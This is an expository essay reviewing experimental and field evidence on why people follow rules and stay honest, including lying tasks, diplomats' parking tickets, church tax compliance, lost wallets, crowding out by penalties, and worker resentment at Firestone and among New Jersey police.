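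To find out whose decision to wait depended on these expectations, the researchers asked 158 people whether they would wait in each of five situations, ranging from one in which at most 20 percent of others disapproved of jumping the light to one in which more than 80 percent did. They asked another 159 people the same question about five situations that differed in how many others waited. Both groups' answers affected their earnings.

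| Answers across the five situations | When disapproval varied | When others' behavior varied |
|---|---|---|
| Always followed the rule | 19% | 20% |
| Followed it above some threshold | 30% | 31% |
| Always broke it | 29% | 34% |
| No consistent direction | 22% | 15% |

When the researchers combined these answers with those from a later repetition of the experiment, 22 or 23 percent of people always followed the rule. They treat this share as a lower bound on respect for rules, because some of the people whose answers varied may respect the rule too. But the samples were small, and some people's answers followed no consistent direction, which suggests that not everyone thought carefully about the questions. Someone who chose "wait" five times just to finish sooner would count as an unconditional rule-follower.

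The label "respect for rules" may also cover a desire for approval from people outside the experiment. A participant who waits at the light although all the others jump it may be imagining what her mother would think. Gächter and colleagues varied what participants believed about each other, not about people they admire, so they can't separate respect for a rule from Byrnes's Approval Reward. People prone to shame did wait more often, as his theory would predict. So did people who called themselves patient, while age, gender and personality made little difference.

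### Watching other people break the rule

In another experiment, 7,312 participants did the task once alone and then again, either alone or while watching one to six other circles that replayed earlier participants' movements. Those who repeated it alone waited 77.2 percent of the time. The rate was slightly higher when everyone else waited, but the difference could be due to chance. In groups with at least two others, a single violator lowered the rate by about eight percentage points. When all six others jumped the light, 55 percent of participants still waited. Among people who had answered the questions about earnings, the rate never fell below 40 percent.

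Bad examples had more influence than good ones, but they did not make rule-following collapse. Gächter and colleagues estimated that a participant's chance of breaking the rule rose by 0.19 percentage points for each extra percentage point of violations among the people she watched. Imagine that 19 percent break the rule when everyone they watch obeys it, and that people then keep watching and copying one another at that rate. Violations would rise from 19 to 22.6 percent, then by smaller and smaller steps until they leveled off at 19 / (1 − 0.19), or about 23.5 percent.

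Among the Soviet officials, each new thief made theft safer for the rest, whereas participants who jumped the light earned the same however many others did it. The participants also saw others only once, and the researchers note that cooperation in related experiments tends to decline when people watch each other repeatedly. Even after this single exposure, people who had seen more violations broke the rule more often in a third round, when they were alone again. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, found that violations also spread in a different task.

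### Adding a victim and a penalty

The last experiment added the missing motives one at a time, with about 500 participants in each version. In the basic version, 55 percent waited. In the second, the researchers set aside one dollar for the Red Cross and cancelled the donation if the participant jumped the light, and 61 percent waited. The third version kept the donation and added a 10 percent chance that a violator would lose all her units. This made almost no difference, as 62 percent waited. When the chance was 90 percent, 78 percent waited.

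A selfish participant would jump the light in the third version and wait in the fourth. Ignoring the time spent moving, she keeps 20 units if she jumps without being penalized and 8 if she waits. The 10 percent chance of losing everything in the third version lowers the average payoff from jumping to 18 units, and the 90 percent chance in the fourth lowers it to 2. Yet most people waited in the third version, and more than a fifth jumped the light in the fourth. Some of those who jumped in the fourth may have been gambling, but 6 percent said they would break the rule whatever others did or thought, even with the severe penalty in place.

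Gächter and colleagues conclude that respect for rules and social expectations explain most rule-following, because 55 of the 78 percent who waited did so before a victim or penalty was introduced. That conclusion depends partly on the order in which they added the motives. Many of the 55 percent would presumably have waited for fear of the penalty even if they had no respect for the rule, but the design attributes none of their waiting to the penalty. Only 38 percent were still breaking the rule when the severe penalty was added, and it led 16 of those 38 points to comply. The experiment shows that people often obey without penalties, but it can't show that penalties matter less than respect for rules.

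Participants may also have waited because a researcher told them to. This would be a flaw in most experiments, but Gächter and colleagues say they meant to study it, since rules are demands that somebody makes. They add that people can follow rules that require harmful acts. A clerk who habitually follows rules would be easy for an honest manager to direct, but a corrupt manager could also easily recruit that clerk into a scheme by making it a rule.

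### Lying about a die

Honesty experiments test something closer to refusing a bribe than experiments with pointless rules do, because participants can take money by making a false report that nobody can check. In a typical coin-flip task, each person flips a coin in private and wins a dollar by reporting heads. If 66 out of 100 people report heads, about 50 of them saw heads, so about 16 of the 50 who saw tails must have lied. The experimenter can estimate how many people lied but can't identify them.

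In die-roll tasks, people report their roll and might receive one dollar for each point they report. Honest reports would average 3.50 dollars, and the average would be 6 dollars if everyone claimed a six, so people can gain at most 2.50 dollars each, on average, by lying. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The Truth About Lies*, reviewed several hundred such experiments with 44,050 decisions. The average claim in die-roll tasks corresponded to 4.24 dollars, so people took about 30 percent of the possible gain. In coin-flip tasks they took 31 percent.

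Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 studies and also found that people lie surprisingly little. By their count, people take only about a quarter of the possible gain from lying, which in the die example means an average claim of about 4.12 dollars. Gächter and colleagues compare the remaining 75 percent with the 48 percent that their own participants gave up, but the 48 percent is a share of all possible earnings, not just of the gain from lying. Measured that way, people in the die example gave up 31 percent, or 1.88 of a possible 6 dollars.

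Gerlach and colleagues estimated the share of liars in die-roll tasks from reports of the lowest score, which nobody has a reason to invent, because an average can't show whether a few people lied as much as possible or many lied a little. About 17 percent of people should roll a one. If only 8 percent report one, about 53 percent of those who rolled it must have claimed a higher score. By this method, 52 percent of participants lied in die-roll tasks, compared with 30 percent in coin-flip tasks. The die-roll figure is an upper limit, since people who roll a one have the most to gain by lying.

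This way of estimating how many people lie is fragile. *Meaningless Means #3*, a 2023 post by Joe, Leif and Uri on the research blog Data Colada, discusses an experiment in which 60 students each flipped a coin four times and earned a euro for every tails. Only about four of them should have seen no tails, but none reported this, so the review recorded that every participant had lied. Joe and colleagues also found that a single study in which people could lie for a chocolate supplied 48 of the 163 coin-flip results. Counting it once would raise the share of coin-flip liars from 30 to 35 percent. Gerlach's team corrected some errors, left out the smallest samples, and put the share of liars at 50 percent for die rolls and 30 percent for coin flips.

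Such averages depend partly on which experiments researchers ran. Gerlach's team also found signs that researchers had published some results selectively, and journals have since retracted several papers on dishonesty amid allegations of fabricated data. It seems safe to say that many people stay honest when nobody can catch them and many cheat, but the exact shares are much less certain.

In a third kind of task, people searched grids for two numbers that add up to ten, then paid themselves for each grid they said they had solved. About 48 percent overstated their score, but on average people claimed only 17 percent of the grids they had not solved. One reason may be that hardly anyone can solve every grid in the time allowed, so a perfect score would have looked suspicious. Abeler's team concluded from new experiments that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

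An office where half the staff behaved like this would steadily lose money on padded expenses, but it might never suffer a large theft and probably wouldn't collapse.

### How far the results are from 99 percent

None of these experiments produced a figure close to 99 percent. About 23 percent of participants followed a pointless rule whatever others did or thought, 78 percent followed it when breaking it would very likely lose them everything, and 84 percent punished someone at least once. If 57.8 percent of auditors, prosecutors and judges were honest, the company in the earlier example would have to audit about 65 percent of its orders, instead of 12.9 percent, to deter the clerk. If only 23 percent were honest, a dishonest clerk would face a 1.2 percent chance of conviction even if the company audited every order.

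But the 23 percent are people who follow the rule even when almost everyone else breaks it. Byrnes's estimate is about societies with an established norm, where conditional followers would behave well too. The closest equivalent in the traffic-light task is when more than 80 percent of others wait, and about 60 percent of people say they would wait in that case. That is far below 99 percent, and it measures only whether people follow the rule, not whether they would also pay to enforce it.

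Byrnes could fairly object that the task leaves out the pride and social approval his theory depends on. He claims that people can come to take pride in almost any norm, but nobody grows up proud of waiting beside a grey square, and no one the participant admires cares whether she waits. A judge, by contrast, has spent years among people who would despise her for taking a bribe. The experiments rule out the claim that 99 percent of people follow every rule they are given, but his estimate doesn't depend on that claim. However, making the rule protect a charity raised compliance by only seven percentage points, so giving a rule a purpose is not enough to make nearly everyone comply.

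The stakes were also tiny. Waiting for the light cost at most about 60 cents, while the clerk could make 50,000 dollars. Gerlach and colleagues examined 33 studies that randomly assigned people to larger or smaller rewards. Larger rewards led to more lying in games where one participant sends another a message about which option pays better, but had no clear effect in the other tasks. Some experiments on gifts and punishment have used stakes worth nearly three months' income. Still, extending any of these results to a bribe worth a year's salary would be risky, because a larger sum is more tempting but most people also consider taking it a more serious offence.

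Working alone among strangers probably makes people less honest in some ways and more honest in others. People outside the laboratory have reputations to lose, and Gerlach's team found about 13 percentage points less cheating in field experiments than in laboratory ones, after adjusting for the type of task and participants. But colleagues can also cheat together. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a review of 123 experimental results with 10,923 participants, found more joint lying when the financial rewards were high and the lies harmed nobody outside the group. When the same people worked together repeatedly, their behavior was correlated. A purchasing department could therefore be more or less honest than a room of strangers, depending on who already works there.

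Most experiments also offer only one or a few chances to cheat, whereas a clerk may have one with every order. If each choice is independent, someone who resists 99 percent of temptations has a 37 percent chance of resisting 100 in a row. People seem to be more consistent than that, since participants in the bucket task tended to make the same choice when they repeated it a month later. Employers can also choose whom to hire and dismiss those they catch cheating, so the share of honest people may be higher in a well-run tax office than in a sample of volunteers.

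## What people do when enforcement is missing, added or tightened

People who cheat in a laboratory gain a few dollars and know that a researcher set up the task. Parking tickets, tax records and lost property show how people treat real rules when they don't think they are in a study. The most useful cases are those where no penalty existed at first, because people who obeyed then can't have done so out of fear of it.

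### Diplomats and parking tickets

Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York ignore parking fines, but the police still wrote the tickets and the city kept the records. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used those records to compare officials from 149 countries. In about five years, the diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over 18 million dollars.

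Some people obey parking rules even without fear of a fine. When New York could not enforce parking fines against UN diplomats, Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each per year and Egypt's 141, while those from Norway, Sweden, Japan and Canada had none. Fisman and Miguel compared these numbers with a standard index of corruption in each home country. They estimated that moving from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's cuts unpaid tickets by about 80 percent. National income did not explain the pattern, which also held for tickets issued late at night and far from the UN.

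However, the index is a poor guide to any single country. Kuwait scored as less corrupt than average but had the worst record, while Colombia and Ecuador scored as fairly corrupt and had no unpaid tickets. The simple correlation between the index and tickets per diplomat was only about 0.18.

In October 2002 the State Department allowed New York City to remove the diplomatic plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets, and the city immediately used this power against 30 countries as a warning to others. Unpaid tickets fell by about 98 percent. Kuwait's average dropped from 249 per diplomat a year to 0.15. Some diplomats may have kept parking illegally but started paying, so Fisman and Miguel repeated the analysis with paid tickets included. Adjusted for the shorter second period, that estimate still implies a fall of about 94 percent. Tickets had already declined after the attacks of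 September 2001, for reasons unrelated to fines, but the later fall was much larger.

The main threat to the comparison between countries is that some governments may have punished their own diplomats for parking violations. Norwegians, for example, might have parked legally because they feared punishment at home. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories on the subject, most of them about the problem in general. Diplomats who got tickets early in their posting also did not leave sooner than others. This evidence makes punishment at home unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because diplomats who feared punishment might never have broken the rules, leaving no punishments to observe.

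Diplomats also collected more tickets the longer they stayed in New York. The article reports an increase of 8.4 percent for each extra month, but its table measures time in logarithms, which would mean only about 6 percent for each doubling of the stay. The proportional increase was largest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, who started with very few tickets. That difference was no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with his or her own record. This is some evidence that good habits wear away where nobody enforces the rule, but not strong evidence.

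Enforcement was unusually easy in New York because illegally parked cars are in plain view and have license plates. The city already had a record of each offence, so it only had to add a punishment, whereas a company that wants to stop kickbacks has to find them first.

### A tax that nobody checked

Members of the Protestant church in part of Bavaria owe a local church tax of 5 to 100 euros a year, depending on income. The church mails each member a letter asking them to work out what they owe and transfer it. It has the legal right to compare payments with state income tax records, which would expose every evader, but it had never done so. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016), in *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance*, obtained both sets of records, so they could see what each person owed and paid.

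In Dwenger and colleagues' 2014 draft of the article, 20.9 percent of members who received the usual letter paid at least what they owed. Most of the rest paid nothing. Slightly more than half of those who paid in full paid the exact amount, and the others gave extra, which the church treats as a donation. The same people tended to pay each year. On average, those who paid in full in 2011 had also done so in about 2.1 of the previous three years, while those who evaded that year had evaded in about 2.8 of them.

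Many members paid exactly the legal amount. Someone who wanted to support the parish could have given any sum, and someone who felt guilty about giving nothing could have eased the guilt with a few euros, so neither motive explains this choice. Dwenger and colleagues conclude that these members felt a duty to obey the law. That fits the behavior of the participants who waited at a pointless traffic light, although the payment rule has a purpose.

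To test whether some members paid because they wrongly believed the church checked, the researchers sent one group a letter stating that it would not check. This had only a small effect. Letters to other groups announcing audits had strong effects on people who had evaded the year before and no clear effect on people who had given extra. The most effective letter said that half of those who paid 10 euros or less would be audited, while nobody who paid more would be. A member who owed 80 euros could therefore avoid any risk of an audit by paying slightly more than 10, and evaders responded much more to this letter than to one announcing the same audit risk whatever they paid.

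Another set of letters offered rewards, such as a chance to be thanked publicly in a local newspaper or to win up to 1,000 euros. J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, a summary by a research centre for randomised trials, reports that evaders became slightly more likely to evade and donors gave more. One explanation is that thanking people for a tax makes it look voluntary. The form of the reward seemed to matter little. If people paid mainly to win their neighbors' approval, public thanks should have worked better than a private lottery, so this result is some evidence against that motive. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes's Approval Reward, which people can supposedly get from imagining approval.

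These numbers may not apply to other taxes. Fewer than 9 percent of eligible members attend services in these parishes, so many people may see the letter as a request for money from an organization they never chose to join. They might feel worse about evading a tax that funded hospitals. The sums are also small enough to forget. But a small bill also makes it easier to be honest, and four-fifths of members still did not pay in full.

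### Income with and without a second record

Most people in rich countries pay most of their income tax, though audits are rare and penalties modest. A Danish experiment points to an explanation other than honesty. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues worked with the tax authority, which thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 people and did not audit the rest.

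Danish employers, banks and pension funds report what they pay people directly to the tax authority. This covers about 95 percent of income, and auditors found that people had hidden only about 0.3 percent of it. They had hidden about 42 percent of the remaining income, such as earnings from self-employment, which appears only on the taxpayer's own return. Weighting the two rates by their shares of income gives overall evasion of a little over 2 percent, so overall evasion can be low even when many people cheat where they can.

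An employee who leaves his salary off his tax return is almost certain to be caught, even if no auditor opens his file, because a computer can compare the return with his employer's report. In the clerk's calculation, *p* is therefore close to 1 for salaries. The low audit rate that makes tax compliance seem so puzzling understates the chance of being caught.

People who run their own businesses may have different attitudes to tax from employees, which would make the comparison misleading. Denmark also fills in income reported by others on the tax return in advance, so people have to change the return to hide it, whereas they can hide other income by leaving it out. The second part of the experiment is less open to these objections. The following year, Kleven and colleagues sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people. The letters raised the income people reported themselves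 but had no effect on income that others had already reported. The auditors could count only the evasion they found, so the true evasion rate for self-reported income may be higher than 42 percent.

Even so, people declared more than half of the income for which the authority had no other record. Some of them presumably feared an audit, and the study can't show how many would have declared it without that fear.

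Reports from employers are useful only if employers don't help their staff to cheat. An employer and a worker could agree to report only half the worker's wage and share the tax they save. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, argue that this is hard to keep up in a large firm, because any one of many employees may reveal it after a quarrel or for a reward. The risk of exposure is another partial answer to the guardian problem that doesn't depend on anyone's conscience. It works less well for a builder with one assistant, and tax authorities do have more trouble with small cash businesses.

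### Lost wallets

The most encouraging field evidence comes from *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019). Research assistants took 17,303 wallets to banks, hotels, post offices, museums and public offices in 40 countries. Each assistant told an employee that he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. The wallets were clear plastic cases holding a grocery list, a key and business cards with an email address. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees wrote to the owner within 100 days.

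About 40 percent of employees who were handed a lost wallet wrote to its owner when it held no money, and 51 percent did when it held a small sum. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers added a third version with 94.15 dollars. The rates there were 46 percent for no money, 61 percent for the small sum and 72 percent for the large one. A selfish employee should have been least likely to report the wallet with the large sum. The wallets that the researchers collected still held almost all the cash.

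Cohn and colleagues suggest that employees reported lost wallets because they cared about the owner and because they didn't want to see themselves as thieves. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet that contained a key than one with the same money and no key. A key is useful only to its owner, so this difference suggests concern for the owner. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing when it held more money, but a key made no clear difference to that feeling.

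Fear seems a poor explanation for the effect of money, because the gap between the versions did not depend on whether the building had security cameras, whether other people were present, or how strict the state's lost property law was. But these checks concern only the extra reports that money produced. Employees in the first 40 percent may still have acted out of fear that the finder would return and ask what had happened.

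The measure has other weaknesses. Many hotels and banks expect their staff to deal with lost property, so writing to the owner may have been part of the employee's job. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, the assistant had also just shown the employee an example of honesty by handing the wallet in. Someone who finds a wallet alone in the street has no such example. And an employee who didn't write about an empty wallet was probably busy or forgetful, since it held little worth stealing.

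The differences between countries are the least secure part of the study. Reporting rates ranged from 14 to 76 percent, with China among the lowest. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, repeated the experiment in China and went back for the wallets. Only about a quarter of the employees had sent an email, but more than three-quarters of the wallets were safe and available for collection. Many employees had evidently kept the wallet for its owner to collect. The effect of money within a country is more secure, and appeared in 38 of the 40 countries. The psychologist Shaul Shalvi, who wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American that this was a very clear and robust finding.

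Few people had expected this result. In a survey, 299 members of the public predicted that people in the United States would report 73 percent of empty wallets but only 55 percent of those containing 94 dollars. Another 279 leading economists predicted little change, from 69 to 66 percent. If people generally overestimate how selfish others are, that belief could itself damage an institution, because many people behave well only as long as they expect others to.

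### Why honesty varies so much between the studies

About a fifth of the church members obeyed the law when they had nothing to fear, while nearly three-quarters of the employees with a well-filled wallet did the decent thing. A fixed share of honest people can't explain both results. The diplomats' records also varied widely, from no offences to several a week, under the same rule in the same streets.

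Part of the difference is probably due to who loses. The wallet belonged to a named man who had lost his key and shopping list with it. A church district or tax office loses only a few euros among millions, and people may find it harder to imagine an organisation's disappointment. Keeping the wallet also means taking somebody else's property, while a tax evader only fails to send money he already has. Finally, the employee had accepted a request made in person. The studies varied only the key and the money separately, so they do not show how much each difference contributes.

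The clerk's situation has features of both. His employer is a faceless victim, and the loss is hidden in the price of paper. But taking a kickback requires him to act, with a partner who knows about it, and most people would call it corrupt. The wallet results suggest that a larger kickback might make him more reluctant as well as more tempted. We don't know whether this holds at 50,000 dollars, because the largest sum in the study was under 100 dollars.

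### When a penalty weakens the motive it was meant to help

Penalties do not always add to inner motives, as they have seemed to so far. Adding pay, fines or surveillance can weaken a person's own motive to do something, an effect called crowding out.

The best-known case comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Gneezy and Rustichini recorded how many parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than three dollars, for arriving at least ten minutes late. Late collections at those centers about doubled over the following weeks, while there was no such change at the four centers without a fine. When the six centers dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, parents there kept arriving late just as often.

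Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, until the fine made lateness look like a service they could buy. Or they may have been entirely selfish but unsure how the center would react to repeated lateness, and feared something worse than a fine, such as losing their place. They then learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. Both explain why lateness persisted after the fine ended, and the study doesn't distinguish between them. It also covers only ten centers and one very small fine.

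A simple extension of the clerk's calculation shows why size matters. Let *m* be the amount of money that would just make up for how bad he would feel about taking a bribe. He refuses as long as

*b* ≤ *pL* + *m*

Suppose *m* is 35,000 dollars. At a 5 percent chance of conviction, *pL* is 20,000, and the total of 55,000 is enough to make him refuse a bribe of 50,000. The company then installs cameras and searches desks, which doubles the chance of conviction and raises *pL* to 40,000. If *m* stayed the same, the total would be 75,000 and he would still refuse. But if he resents the searches so much that *m* falls to 5,000, the total is 45,000 and he takes the bribe. At a 15 percent chance, *pL* alone is 60,000, so he refuses even if *m* is zero. Tighter enforcement can therefore backfire when it offends people but is still too weak to deter them by itself.

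Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar pattern with pay in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). Students answered 50 test questions for a fixed fee. Those who got nothing extra solved about 28 on average, those who got a tenth of a shekel per correct answer solved 23, and those who got a full shekel solved nearly 35.

### Control as a sign of distrust

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) isolated the effect of being controlled. One player, the agent, received 120 points and decided how many to give up, and another, the principal, received two points for each point given up. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave him free or force him to give up at least 10. A selfish agent would give up 0 if free and 10 if forced, so a principal who expected selfishness should always have imposed the minimum.

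When principals could impose a minimum of 10 points, agents left free gave 23.0 points on average and those held to the minimum gave 17.5, so the principal earned 46 points by trusting and 35 by controlling. With a minimum of 5 points, the gap was wider, at 25.1 against 12.2. With a minimum of 20, it almost disappeared, at 26.7 against 25.4, because controlled agents had to give so much anyway. Most principals who could impose the 10-point minimum left the agent free.

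The averages combine two opposite effects. Suppose half of the agents are selfish and give up nothing when free, while the other half are willing and give up 46. The average is 23. If control raises the selfish half to 10 but offends the willing half, who drop to 25, the average falls to 17.5, as in the experiment. Each selfish agent gives 10 more under control and each willing agent gives 21 less, so control raises the average only if more than 21 of every 31 agents, or about 68 percent, are selfish. On these invented numbers, checking would increase payments in a church district where 79 percent evade, but it might reduce effort among staff who mostly do good work unasked.

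Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) partly replicated this result in *Hidden costs of control*, running the low and medium versions four more times with 476 participants. Many agents again gave less when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to cancel what control gained from the selfish ones. People do seem to resent control, but the claim that control generally backfires is not well supported.

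It may also matter that the principal in the experiment chose to control one particular person. A clerk who joins a company where three people approve every order has little reason to take the rule as an insult, since it existed before he arrived and applies to everyone. Employers who tighten the rules for one department after years of trust run a greater risk of insulting the people who work there.

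### How common crowding out is

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives often changed people's social motives, sometimes weakening them and less often strengthening them. They describe four ways this can happen. An incentive may reveal what the person who set it thinks of others, as in Falk and Kosfeld's game. It may suggest to people what kind of situation they are in, as when a fine makes lateness seem like something they can buy. People may resent it because they want to decide for themselves. Over a longer period, it may also change what they learn to value.

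The same four routes can work in the other direction. A fine can signal that most people condemn an act, and people who see free-riders punished may be more willing to contribute because they no longer feel like fools for doing so. This is probably one reason contributions rose so much in Fehr and Gächter's games once players could punish each other. Ireland's tax on plastic shopping bags is a possible case outside the laboratory. From 2002 shoppers paid 15 cents a bag, and Convery, McDonnell and Ferreira (2007) report in *The most popular tax in Europe?* that use fell by around 90 percent. A publicity campaign had explained the tax as a way to reduce litter. But bags had been free and were easy to do without, so the price alone may explain much of the drop.

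A selection of 50 experiments can't show how often crowding out occurs in ordinary life, because researchers tend to run such experiments where they suspect an effect. Field results are less consistent. Dwenger and colleagues called them mixed in 2014, and in their published article they report no crowding out in the church tax, since members who had already been paying did not pay less when the church threatened audits. In *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023) followed people in Sweden whom researchers had paid about 24 dollars to get a first COVID-19 vaccination. They found no sign that the payment made people less willing to get later doses or weakened their sense of civic duty.

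The weaker penalty in Gächter and colleagues' traffic-light experiments did no visible harm either. It was too small to deter a selfish participant, and crowding out should do the most damage with penalties that small. But a computer imposed it in a task that lasted under a minute, so participants had little reason to feel distrusted.

### Whether penalties and social motives replace each other

In the cases with the best data, penalties and social motives mostly restrained different people. Audit letters got church members who had been evading to pay more, but didn't change what donors paid. Removing license plates could change little for Norwegian diplomats, who already had no parking tickets, but it nearly ended violations by Kuwaiti diplomats. Where this pattern holds, an institution gains from having both penalties and social motives, because each restrains people the other misses.

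Enforcement and social instincts can also support each other over time. If honest diplomats did grow careless during years without enforcement, then penalties protect good habits as well as restraining people who lack them. Conditional cooperators stop cooperating when others cheat, so a penalty that deters the first few cheats may keep many more people honest without being imposed on them.

Enforcement and people's own motives replace each other under narrower conditions. The day-care fine was small, put a price on something that parents had treated as an obligation, and may have reassured them that nothing worse would follow. An employer who expects kickbacks and sets a penalty of a few hundred dollars would be making the same mistake. A severe penalty that people regard as fair seems much less likely to weaken their own motives, although researchers haven't tested this enough because severe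 penalties are hard to assign at random.

The evidence from the wallets and the donors does not show that goodwill alone could support an institution. The local church tax has survived with four-fifths of members underpaying, but only because the parishes hardly depend on it. It brings in about 9 percent of their revenue per member, while another 87 percent comes from a much larger church tax that the state's tax offices collect.

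## Studies of effort, fraud and callous people inside organisations

The Bavarian parishes could largely do without goodwill, and an employer who pays and supervises his staff might be able to do without theirs. Labor disputes offer a way to check, because staff sometimes withdraw their goodwill while keeping to their contracts.

### Working to rule

In a work-to-rule, employees do exactly what their contracts and rule books require and nothing more. Unions use it in place of a strike because staff stay at work and the employer has no obvious ground for punishing them. *Following The "Book of Rules"*, an old text from the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical American union, explains how to slow a railway this way. Under the rule book, the engineer and fireman had to examine every part of the engine before taking it out, and the brakeman had to inspect the machinery along the whole train.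 Presumably, crews skipped much of this on ordinary days and their managers let them.

Staff can also turn down work that their contract leaves optional. *Long Island Rail Road v. System Federation No. 156*, an American court case, concerns a dispute on a commuter railroad in the summer of 1968. Until 25 July, the railroad had little trouble finding union members to work overtime. On 12 August it cancelled 51 trains, and the next morning it cancelled another 32, which normally carried about 22,000 passengers. The men had probably stopped accepting overtime, which would mean that the timetable had depended on their willingness to work it.

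This suggests another way to interpret the experiments with pointless rules. A participant who waits at a red light for no reason would make an obedient brakeman, but trains would run late if everyone on the railway behaved that way. Organisations need people who know which rules matter and use their judgement about the rest, which requires some interest in what the rules are for.

### Resentment among tire makers and police

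A study of car tires gives a better measure of what an employer loses when staff feel badly treated. In August 2000, Firestone and Ford recalled 14.4 million tires, many of which tended to shed their tread at speed. Regulators linked the Firestone tires they were investigating to 271 deaths. Krueger and Mas (2004), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, examined whether a labor dispute at Firestone's plant in Decatur, Illinois, had contributed.

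In early 1994 the company demanded 12-hour shifts that rotated between day and night, and 30 percent lower pay for new workers. The union went on strike in July, the company hired replacements almost at once, and the two sides did not settle until December 1996. Workers at Decatur still made tires largely by hand, and had considerable freedom in how carefully they wrapped the steel belts. Krueger and Mas reported in a 2002 working paper that, four years after production, tires made there during the dispute were at least 15 times as likely to have led to a claim for damage or injury as tires from other plants. After adjusting for the tires' age, the number produced and lasting differences between plants, they estimated that the dispute multiplied Decatur's claims by about 4.4.

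The replacement workers' limited training is a poor explanation for when the faulty tires were made. Claims were unusually frequent for tires made in early 1994, when the regular workers still made all the tires and had just heard the company's demands. They were frequent again for tires made in late 1995 and early 1996, when returning strikers worked beside their replacements. Hot roads and careless drivers can't explain the pattern either, because Firestone's own laboratory tests, at a fixed speed, load and temperature, also found more failures among tires made during the dispute.

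Krueger and Mas could not tell whether workers were careless, exhausted or too hostile to cooperate. Production quotas may also have contributed, since employees testified that they had orders to pierce blisters in the sidewalls with an awl. Self-interest may have played a part too, because a worker who expects to lose his job has less future pay to protect and may take less care even if he bears no grudge. Krueger and Mas also studied only one firm, and could do so only because its tires had failed so badly.

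Police officers in New Jersey provide a cleaner test, because those who lost a pay dispute stayed in their jobs and still got a raise. Between 1978 and 1996, when a city and its police union could not agree on pay, an arbitrator normally had to choose between their final offers. Mas (2006), in *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance*, studied 383 of these decisions in 255 cities. Where the police lost, they had asked for an average raise of 7.9 percent and received 6.4. Before the decisions, cities where the police lost looked much like cities where they won, and neither side could easily predict the arbitrator's choice, so the outcome was close to random.

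In the months that followed, police who had won solved 12 percent more crimes per resident than police who had lost, or about three more crimes a month in a city of average size. Reported crime was 5.5 percent higher after a loss, and people arrested by the losing officers were less likely to go to prison, perhaps because those officers gave prosecutors less help. Police performance fell more when the award was further below the union's demand. Among winners, the size of the employer's rejected offer made no difference, which suggests that disappointment drove the result.

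That is a large effect for 1.5 percentage points of pay, but policing didn't come close to collapsing, since the police who lost still solved about 89 crimes for every 100 solved by those who won. Arrests are an imperfect measure of good policing, and only about 9 percent of expiring contracts went to arbitration over pay, so these departments may have been unusually quarrelsome. Still, the laws, penalties and supervisors were the same after a win as after a loss, and they didn't prevent the gap in crimes solved.

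### Identifying with the organisation

A police officer's salary hardly depends on whether he makes one more arrest, so he must make it largely for other reasons. Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, thought economists had missed the most important one, which is that people come to treat an organisation's aims as their own. Economists' theories of the firm dealt with contracts, hidden information and opportunism, but left out this identification, as well as authority and coordination. He pointed out that large organisations, including government ones, often work very well even though profit can motivate most of their staff only indirectly.

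Herbert Simon thought that identification affects what people notice as well as what they want. Nobody has time to consider every option, and Koumakhov (2016), in *Simon on Social Identification*, shows how often Simon returned to the idea that, inside organisations, group membership largely determines which options get attention. This may explain why most purchasing clerks never start looking for bribes. A clerk who thinks of himself as the company's buyer compares prices and checks deliveries, and it doesn't occur to him to study the auditor's habits. He seldom thinks of taking a bribe at all, whereas in Byrnes's account he thinks of it and feels uncomfortable. The drawback of this narrow attention is that a clerk who identifies only with the purchasing department may take pride in saving money on paper that jams other departments' printers.

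Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, put identification into a form that economists can compare with pay. They write a worker's well-being as

*U* = ln *y* − *e* + *I* − *t*|*ē* − *e*|

Here *y* is income, *e* is effort and *I* is the satisfaction of belonging to a category of people. The ideal effort for that category is *ē*, and *t* measures how much it hurts to depart from the ideal. An insider identifies with the firm, and his ideal is high effort. An outsider's ideal is to do as little as possible, so if he works hard for the money, he suffers both from the effort and from acting against his self-image. Akerlof and Kranton's example of an outsider is Mike, a steelworker who worked because he feared unemployment, sometimes dented the steel on purpose, and got into fights in taverns after work.

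An invented example shows how this affects wages. Suppose the employer cannot see effort, only whether the year went well, and that hard work raises the chance of a good year from 40 to 80 percent. Hard work takes 0.2 more effort than easy work. A worker with no identity at stake chooses hard work only if 0.4 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of good-year pay to bad-year pay is at least 0.2. The threshold is 0.2(1 − *t*) for an insider and 0.2(1 + *t*) for an outsider. If *t* is 0.5, good-year pay must be 65 percent above bad-year pay for the first worker, 28 percent for the insider and 112 percent for the outsider. Once *t* reaches 1, the insider needs no bonus.

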